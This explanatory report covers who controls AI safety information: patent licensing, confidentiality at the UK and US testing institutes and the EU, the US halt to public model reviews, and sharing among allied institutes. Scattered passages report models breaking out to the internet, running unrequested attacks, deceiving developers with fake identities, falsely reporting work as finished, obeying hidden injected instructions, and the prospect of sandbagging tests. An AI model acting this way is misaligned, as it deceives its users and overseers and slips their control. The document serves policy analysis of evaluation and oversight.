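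The main difference from the American license is that the Alignment Project can let others use the technology by sublicensing it. If a grantee patented a method for reducing deception and refused to license it, the project could quickly offer it to every major developer without using anything like march-in rights. It could also attach conditions to each sublicense.

But the same power could increase capability spillover. Some of the fund's partners are AI companies, and the answer to applicants doesn't specify which partners can use the license or who can grant sublicenses. A grantee who wanted to keep a cost-saving method away from the largest AI companies might find that the license already allowed one of them to use it. Applicants have little chance of changing these terms, because AISI says the funding agreement is typically not negotiable. A future round could fix the problem by naming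 who may grant a sublicense and requiring a check for spillover before one is granted.

### Licensing a method for safety but not for capability

The simplest way to spread the university's method is to let everyone use it for free. Volvo did this with the three-point seat belt, which it patented in 1959 and allowed other carmakers to use. A public promise not to sue would also reassure academics, since US patent law has almost no exception for research. But publishing the method without a patent would cost less and have nearly the same effect. Either way, every developer would get the 40% savings.

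A conditional license could be more selective. The university could offer free use to developers that test their models for deception and publish the results, and refuse or charge everyone else. It can't sensibly license the method for honesty and forbid its use to save money, because the same training run does both. It might forbid licensees to spend the savings on larger training runs, but a company could easily claim it had planned the larger run anyway.

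Capability spillover gives the university bargaining power when it offers such a license, because even a company that dislikes the conditions would be reluctant to give up a 40% cut in training costs. The university could therefore obtain safety commitments that companies wouldn't otherwise make. If the conditions were too demanding, however, some developers would switch to another cheap method that has no effect on honesty.

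The university would need to settle its license conditions before signing. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that a failed startup's patent license from Texas A&M University remained active after the startup became a company that makes money by enforcing patents. Law360's *Universities May Want To Put NPE Clauses In IP Licenses* reports that lawyers expect universities will have to decide early how they want licensees to use their patents. With an AI method, the university would also have to anticipate a licensee changing its safety policy or being bought by a less careful company.

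The university may not be able to get a patent. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable, and training methods consist largely of mathematics. The outlook has improved somewhat since September 2025, when a patent office panel overturned a rejection of a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without losing its earlier skills. The panel treated this as an improvement in how the model itself works, an argument the university could also make. But courts don't have to follow the patent office and could later invalidate the university's patent. British law also excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such".

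The patent office normally publishes an application after 18 months but often takes longer to grant the patent, and the university can't sue anyone for infringement until it does. Developers could use the method in the meantime or replace it with something better. A US patent also generally doesn't cover training in other countries, so a Chinese company could follow the published instructions in China without needing a license.

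Even in the United States, the university would struggle to learn who was using its method. Companies train models on their own computers, and a finished model may carry no clear trace of how it was trained. A model that rarely deceives its users could have been trained with many other techniques. Without evidence such as a former employee's account or a hint in a technical report, the university would have trouble even starting a lawsuit. Companies that agreed to a license would be easier to monitor, especially if its conditions concerned something visible, such as publishing the results of deception tests. Companies that ignored the patent would be the hardest to catch, and they would not have agreed to any safety conditions.

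## Developer information held by government safety institutes

Government safety institutes, which test AI models or study their safety, depend on developer information. This means unpublished facts about models, methods or tests that an AI company gives to a government body, usually on condition that most of them stay private. These facts may include some training methods that the company otherwise keeps as trade secrets.

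Suppose a company tells an institute that a training shortcut made its model report unfinished work as finished, and explains how it fixed the problem. Competitors may well use the same shortcut and have the same fault. Whether the institute can warn them depends on how it got the information.

### What institutes need and why companies hesitate

When a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about what the model could do if someone bypassed the refusal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore asks companies for a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse, and for the ability to turn off other safeguards and train the model further. AISI also wants regular talks with the staff who know the model best, as well as the results of the company's own tests. If the company's scores are much higher than AISI's,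 AISI's testers have probably missed something.

Early access also lets a company fix problems before launch. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, internal security information and data on its safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defenses.

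Companies have resisted handing over their model weights. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) recounts that the UK government asked for them in 2023. The companies considered the weights their most valuable property and feared that other governments, democratic or not, would ask for them too. Officials dropped the request when they realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

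A company that watched AISI's tests on its own servers might adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. AISI keeps details of its methods confidential for the same reason.

OpenAI has described incidents in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, accessed the public internet during outside evaluations. One happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had turned on internet access so that the models could find their own tools. In October 2026, AISI announced security changes to its evaluations and acknowledged that some work remained.

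### Voluntary agreements in the UK

Britain relies mainly on voluntary cooperation from developers. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models and more sharing of technical information. The memorandum lasts three years and isn't legally binding. It has no rule about who may publish findings and no penalty for a breach, but it allows separate binding agreements, which could include both.

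Inside AISI, access to developer information depends on a person's role. Each group with access has a list of named members, who see only what they need. Staff use code names for the main AI companies and for each test of an unreleased model. AISI's conclusions can reach more people than the raw information, since the UK government says it draws on AISI's findings in its dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries.

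AISI decides what to publish, within limits it has described only in general terms. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. In January 2026 a minister, citing commercial and security sensitivities, told Parliament that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI is testing or can access (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

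Members of the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but several exemptions could cover developer information:

- Section 41 protects information that someone else gave the government in confidence, if releasing it would allow that person to sue. The act has no separate public interest test for this exemption, although a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether a lawsuit could succeed.
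- Section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests. Officials may withhold the information only if the public interest in doing so outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so they must release it if the two are equal. ONR (2026), Britain's nuclear regulator, needed extra time to weigh the two sides before answering one request.
- Section 24 protects national security and has a similar public interest test.

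Section 41 would probably cover the company's explanation of how it fixed the faulty shortcut. It would fit AISI's own test scores less well, because AISI produced them and didn't obtain them from the company. To withhold the scores, officials would more likely have to use section 43 or 24 and consider the public interest.

The public interest test doesn't guarantee disclosure. In December 2025 the Information Commissioner, who reviews refusals, let the technology department withhold records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment, as ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) reports. In ICO's *Atomic Weapons Establishment* (2026), the commissioner accepted national security as a reason to withhold the value of a computing contract. The UK government refused a request for its legal agreements with Anthropic and several other organizations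 without applying the test, because answering would have cost too much.

An AISI employee who leaked the company's fix could lose their job, and the company could sue for breach of confidence. Giving a trade secret to a foreign power can bring up to 14 years in prison under the National Security Act 2023. A company can also stop cooperating, even without a breach. In September 2026 Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, although it gave access to similar US organizations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro couldn't confirm why.

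### Testing agreements and trade secrets law in the US

CAISI, the US center that tests AI models, also relies on voluntary agreements. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide models with few or no safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024. The article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration didn't disclose the details. The testing group includes staff from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, so a company that signs with the center may be sharing its model with several agencies.

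In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Companies can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The test for deciding which models qualify is classified. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not provide for public reports. The administration has also declined to publish its AI security framework. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that groups on the left and right wrote a letter asking for its release.

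Even if the public cannot see the agreements, two laws limit what officials may release. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Information shared under a testing agreement with a nondisclosure clause would easily meet that standard.

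Unlike section 43 of the British act, Exemption 4 doesn't require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. Agencies do generally have to consider whether release would foreseeably harm an interest that the exemption protects. Before releasing a company's information, an agency normally has to notify the company and hear its objections. The company can then sue to stop the release. People who want the information have no comparable chance to object to a testing agreement before the government signs it.

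The second law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and certain other business information without legal authorization. An employee who breaks it can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The company can't sue under the act itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that only the government can enforce it.

A CAISSI employee who told other developers how the company had fixed its model would therefore risk prosecution unless the company consented, even if the disclosure made their models safer. The employee could probably still warn everyone to check whether their models report unfinished work as finished, without describing the fix. As in Britain, the center's own test results are harder to protect as information "obtained from" a company, so the center has more legal freedom to publish scores than methods. It has nonetheless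 stopped publishing its research.

### Legal powers in the European Union

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the act, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, especially after a warning from the act's scientific panel. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model through the developer's servers or by other means, including access to source code.

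From August 2026, the act lets the Commission fine developers that refuse a request or answer it with misleading information. The fine can be up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million for a refusal that carries no fine in Britain.

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. So the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could read about the company's fix and show it to an appointed expert, but neither could publish it.

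The Commission could publish its own conclusions if it left the protected information out. A citizen could request the rest under the EU's rules on access to documents, which protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 78 also recognizes the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive. One covers people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in order to protect the general public interest. An honest engineering mistake in a training run probably wouldn't count as wrongdoing.

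Article 78 sets no penalty for officials who leak. EU staff have a separate duty of professional secrecy under the treaties and can be disciplined for breaching it, and a company can sue the Union for damages. National officials are subject to their own countries' laws, so the consequences of the same leak could differ by country.

Legal powers are a poor substitute for some of what AISI gets voluntarily. The Commission can demand a document it knows to ask for, but it would struggle to compel an engineer to mention an odd result in casual conversation. Its powers are also designed to check whether models on the European market comply with the rules, so they are less suited to routine testing before launch. If the company discovered its faulty shortcut in a model it never released, the Commission might never hear about it.

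### The December 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

A recent report by the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much an institute can publish from access of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had tested them with their cyber safeguards off. It named both models, whereas its first published results, in May 2024, identified the five models only by color (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024).

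AISI's disclosures were fairly detailed, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also admitted that a setup error had given the models more initial access than it intended, and that no security team was watching the network.

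AISI shared much less about how the models got in. Thesis9 describes them forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, but gives no steps that an attacker could follow. It also doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the models or how the disabled safeguards work. AISI had good reasons to withhold details of the attack regardless of what OpenAI wanted, because they might help criminals and publishing them would make the network less useful for testing other models.

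Thesis9 neither mentions nor rules out a review by OpenAI before publication. A company could reasonably ask to check a draft for trade secrets, which would also give it a chance to argue about the wording. The report states that its results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. OpenAI would want this caveat more than any other, but it is true and readers need it, so its inclusion isn't evidence of pressure.

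The report was also easy for OpenAI to accept, because the company had already given both GPT-6.2 models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", in a November 17 document. AISI's results supported that rating two weeks later.

A better test of AISI's independence came in September. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Despite these unfavorable findings, OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

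In both cases AISI tested a model before its launch and published the results afterward. The public could use them to prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses after the December report, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). But nobody outside the company and the government could use the findings beforehand to argue about whether OpenAI should launch the model.

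### The dismissals at OpenAI

Developer information reaches outside evaluators through particular employees, who have to judge what they may share. In fall 2026 OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July. Employees who deal with government institutes such as AISI or CAISI could face the same difficulty in judging what to share.

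OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called the matter a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It didn't say publicly what each person had done. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and it didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

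The three dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing materials.

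They also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article about security concerns over the Astra model. In their letter, they warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can legitimately punish someone who gives an evaluator information outside the agreed terms, and it may be unable to describe the violation without revealing more. But OpenAI employees now know that a colleague whose work was talking to an evaluator lost his job, and that he says those conversations were the reason. Some will probably share less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A written list of what the contact person may disclose would protect both the employee and the company better than a general policy on sensitive information.

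### What the public gets in return

Confidentiality clearly helps safety institutes get access to models that developers don't release. AISI could hardly have measured what GPT-6.2 Astra can do without safeguards if OpenAI hadn't trusted it with a version that lacked them, and the result is now public. An institute that published everything it learned would soon be testing only commercially available models.

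Because the institutes depend on companies for access, the companies influence what the public learns, mostly without having to censor anything. They choose which models to submit, and when. TIME reported in early 2025 that British officials thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonize them and risk losing access. It also found that AISI often didn't disclose its results, or whether companies had acted on them. Outsiders can't tell from AISI's published reports how strong this influence is, because they don't know how many unfavorable findings stayed private.

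Members of Parliament could examine those findings on the public's behalf, in private if necessary, but some would need a closer relationship with AISI to do so. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

Confidentiality can also harm alignment research. An institute that tests several companies' models may be the only body able to notice that they share a fault. If three companies each report privately that a training shortcut makes their models overstate their progress, the institute can discuss each model with its developer, but it may be unable to tell any of them that the other two have the same problem, or that one has solved it. Removing the names would help only a little, because there are so few leading developers that a specific technical lesson could reveal its source.

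Companies can agree to share such lessons. Google DeepMind (2025) expects its partnership with AISI to lead to joint reports and publications, and has already worked with AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Sharing is easiest when a lesson gives nobody a commercial advantage. If the company's fix also made its model better at long jobs, sharing it would give competitors both the fix and the better performance, so the company would have much less reason to let the institute share it.

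## The halt to public reports by the US AI testing center

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI, the US center that tests AI models, to stop publishing its model reviews, according to news reports that cite unnamed sources. The reported motive was national security, not the protection of company secrets. In August, the administration finished rules for testing models before release, which it also kept private.

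### What CAISI published before June 2026

Most of CAISI's public model reports were about Chinese systems, because the president had told the center in his AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

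CAISI published another report on DeepSeek on May 1, 2026. It put the company's new V4 Pro model about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results and kept some of the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. In one secret test, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

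The report also explained how CAISI combined the scores. CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which RLHF reward models also use to compare two answers. On CAISI's final scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's. Outsiders could criticize this method without seeing the secret questions.

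After the halt, the public learned much less about unreleased American models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the center's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The companies had therefore never promised the reports that the center stopped publishing.

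### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order invites companies to show the government their models before release. According to the text in the Federal Register, it also directs several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

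The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define this phrase or specify who applies it, so it could permit nearly full disclosure or almost none.

Under another clause, the order does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over the new rules. The clause didn't apply because the department had used a separate legal power, but the directive gave other companies a new reason to question how voluntary their cooperation was. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

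The order does not mention CAISI or require it to stop publishing. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

### The instruction to stop

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a June 9 Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. According to the story, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The officials were increasingly concerned that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

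Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. If so, the pause may have been partly about which agency would be in charge. In the reply Gizmodo quotes, a White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and did not mention the reports.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter dated June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and took the threat of foreign theft seriously, but he thought open findings helped other researchers. He said the V4 Pro report publicly compared Chinese and American models, and the 2025 report helped businesses that wanted to avoid unsafe Chinese ones. He asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

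On July 8 CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause, either because of the Action Plan or complaints like Budd's, but neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

In early December the center's news page at NIST also listed an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August, as well as joint work with the UK's AISI and advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The center was accepting comments until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves what people can do.

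The center continued to publish general guidance and reports on Chinese models, so ABC News's statement in November that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad. The missing reports are those on new American models. These were already rare, so the effect of the halt is hard to measure from the published record alone.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for testing models before release. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. It was unclassified, the official said, but that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies in the process would receive the details. White House staff went over the framework with invited companies the next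 day. Other companies had to guess what it contained, as did allied governments that might want early access to American models.

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit behind the complaint, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the outside organizations that get models early. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order had called for. It did not request the classified tests or the threshold.

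One of its arguments was about safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but researchers working on that problem could not tell whether the government's framework tested for it.

The first release, in September, contained 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all the text was redacted, leaving little beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

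In a letter of October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The accompanying index describes them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect internal deliberations and legal advice.
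- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, is the only record that the government offers on legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners for particular models. The government says it drew these names from the companies' confidential customer lists.

The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

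The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because that exemption applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document afterward. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. Classification would also restrict the framework to people with security clearances, and it isn't clear that everyone at the August meetings with companies had one.

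### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, which cited an unnamed official, that three of the center's senior staff would move to the White House and work under Cairncross and Kratsios. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the center. By then the center had its current name, CAISSI, which includes "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

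Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried on November 8, that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The former officials asked to remain anonymous to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money.

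The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April it hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the center. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

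The anonymous sources agree that the White House has gained influence over the center, but their accounts don't show that anyone has changed a finding. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such a change while the findings stay private.

### Results, methods and rules

The administration has withheld test results, test methods and the framework's rules, and its security arguments are much stronger for some of these than for others.

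Keeping test methods secret is the easiest kind of secrecy to defend. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, strongly criticizes the order, but in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) she accepts that publishing the cyber benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train a model to do badly enough on them to stay under the threshold.

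This argument justifies keeping the questions and perhaps the threshold secret, but not everything about the method. CAISI's report on V4 Pro kept the PortBench tasks secret but disclosed what they measured, how much computing each model could use and how uncertain the combined scores were. A classified process might hide those details too. Hickok adds that some of a developer's engineers might not learn how their model scored, because they lack clearances. She also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

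The risk of publishing test results depends on timing and detail. If the center finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks, publishing the result before the hospitals can prepare might help criminals or show a foreign state which model to steal. Once the model is public, criminals can test it themselves, so an overall score mostly helps people who need to improve their defenses. Britain's AISI still publishes such results for American models after their release.

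The GLM-5.2 report also weakens the case for withholding results. It rated a model anyone could download about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Criminals could use that information at least as easily as a score for a closed American model, whose developer can watch for misuse and block accounts. Officials could reasonably reply that the strongest American models are more dangerous and that their exact abilities are worth hiding from rivals. But the pattern also fits a commercial motive, since reports on Chinese models tend to make American ones look good.

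The reported pause also seems to have covered more than cyber results. Suppose CAISI discovered that a new American model often reports unfinished work as finished. This would matter to anyone who relied on the model but be of little use to an attacker. Unlike classification, an informal instruction to stop publishing does not require officials to say what damage publication would cause or to set an end date, so it can also keep alignment results from the public without a security reason.

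The administration's case for secrecy is weakest for the rules. The names of trusted partners may deserve protection, because a list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest anyone who wanted to steal it. The government also has some reason to limit the sensitive details it collects, since the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering model details and cyber threat data in one place could attract attackers. But publishing the criteria for choosing partners, the length of a review and the way a company can contest a designation would reveal much less. If the seven-page framework mentions a classified threshold, officials could black out that passage and release the rest. They say no part of the document can be released separately, and a court may have to decide whether that is true.

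Secret rules also make favoritism harder to detect. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has used its regulatory power to play companies against each other and punished AI companies for limiting how the government uses their technology. A company that doesn't get early access to a model can't tell whether it failed a security test or lacked the right connections. The public also can't check how voluntary the framework is, because a review that is voluntary on paper could still set conditions that no major developer would dare refuse.

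## Sharing safety results among allied institutes

A government that keeps AI test results from the public can still show them to its allies. In 2026 the US testing center stopped publishing reviews of new American models, but it still belongs to an international network of safety institutes that Britain coordinates. Members mostly share methods for testing AI models. An institute that learns of a private finding about one company's model often doesn't share it with the others.

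### The 2024 agreement and the network

In April 2024 the US and British governments agreed that their institutes would share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. They could do this because both companies had given both institutes access.

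A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

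The network's pilot exercise showed why institutes need to compare methods. The US, Britain and Singapore tested the same model on the same school math problems. The American testers measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. After the three debugged their tests, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, according to NIST. If each institute had tested a different model, they might have mistaken a setup error for a real difference in ability.

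### A joint test of AI agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Every member of the network except the United States took part. The network published a first account in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU's part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

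Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave each of two models 156 tasks in English, along with translations of them in eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that involved a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could easily do something unsafe by accident, for example by posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

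Two other models and people who knew the languages judged the results. The human judges passed the larger model on 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 14% to 35%. The judge models disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient.

The pass rates measure more than safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get its tools to work, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. A more capable agent would therefore score better even if it were no more careful. Each figure also came from a single run, in which a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

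Britain led a second part, on hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia each ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks and varied the settings, but few of the changes made much difference. One model used all 2.5 million tokens it was allowed in about 81% of its failures on the harder tasks, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model was pursuing approaches that didn't work. Both models had stopped gaining much before they reached a million tokens. An institute with little money can use that result to decide when to stop a test.

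The participants shared tasks, simulated tools, code, annotation guides, scores and records of what the agents did. Most of the tasks came from public datasets, though Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The report identifies the models only by letter, so nobody can use it to choose a safer product. The tests did not require access to an unreleased model. The United States did not take part, but the hacking tests used code that its center had already put online.

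Agents had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them, and that finding has already led the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) to run a joint test of the problem.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to best practice, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and drawing out a model's full abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a paper by Canada's institute in favor of "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain their aims and methods as fully as they could but withhold items such as datasets on biological weapons and new ways around a model's safeguards. The American center takes part in these discussions, though NIST (2026) wrote in February that the center would also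 use them to "advocate for U.S. interests".

### Why a finding stops at the first institute

Suppose the company with the faulty training shortcut is American and has told Britain's AISI how it stopped its model from reporting unfinished work as finished. Australia's institute is testing another company's model, which may have the same fault. AISI can share its general method for detecting false reports, but it may have to overcome several obstacles to share the first company's explanation.

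If the developer's agreement with AISI covers only the British government, AISI needs the developer's consent before it tells Australia anything confidential. The developer may hesitate, because each new recipient increases the risk that a competitor will learn the fix.

Classification is a second obstacle. If either government has classified the explanation, the Australian researchers need security clearances, and their government needs an agreement to protect the information. The two countries have such agreements, but an institute staffed mostly by academics may have few people cleared to read the explanation.

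Even cleared recipients usually have to follow originator control, which bars them from passing on secret information without the consent of the government that produced it. Intelligence services share more freely under this rule because they can still decide who else reads their reports. But consent becomes harder to get as more governments contribute. If Britain adds its own tests to an American finding and sends the result to Australia, Australia may need permission from both countries before it can warn Japan.

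Originator control is strong but not absolute. In 2010 an English court published seven paragraphs summarizing American intelligence about the treatment of a prisoner, over the British government's objection that publishing them would damage cooperation. An American court had already made much of the substance public. The British Parliament later passed a law that made such disclosures less likely.

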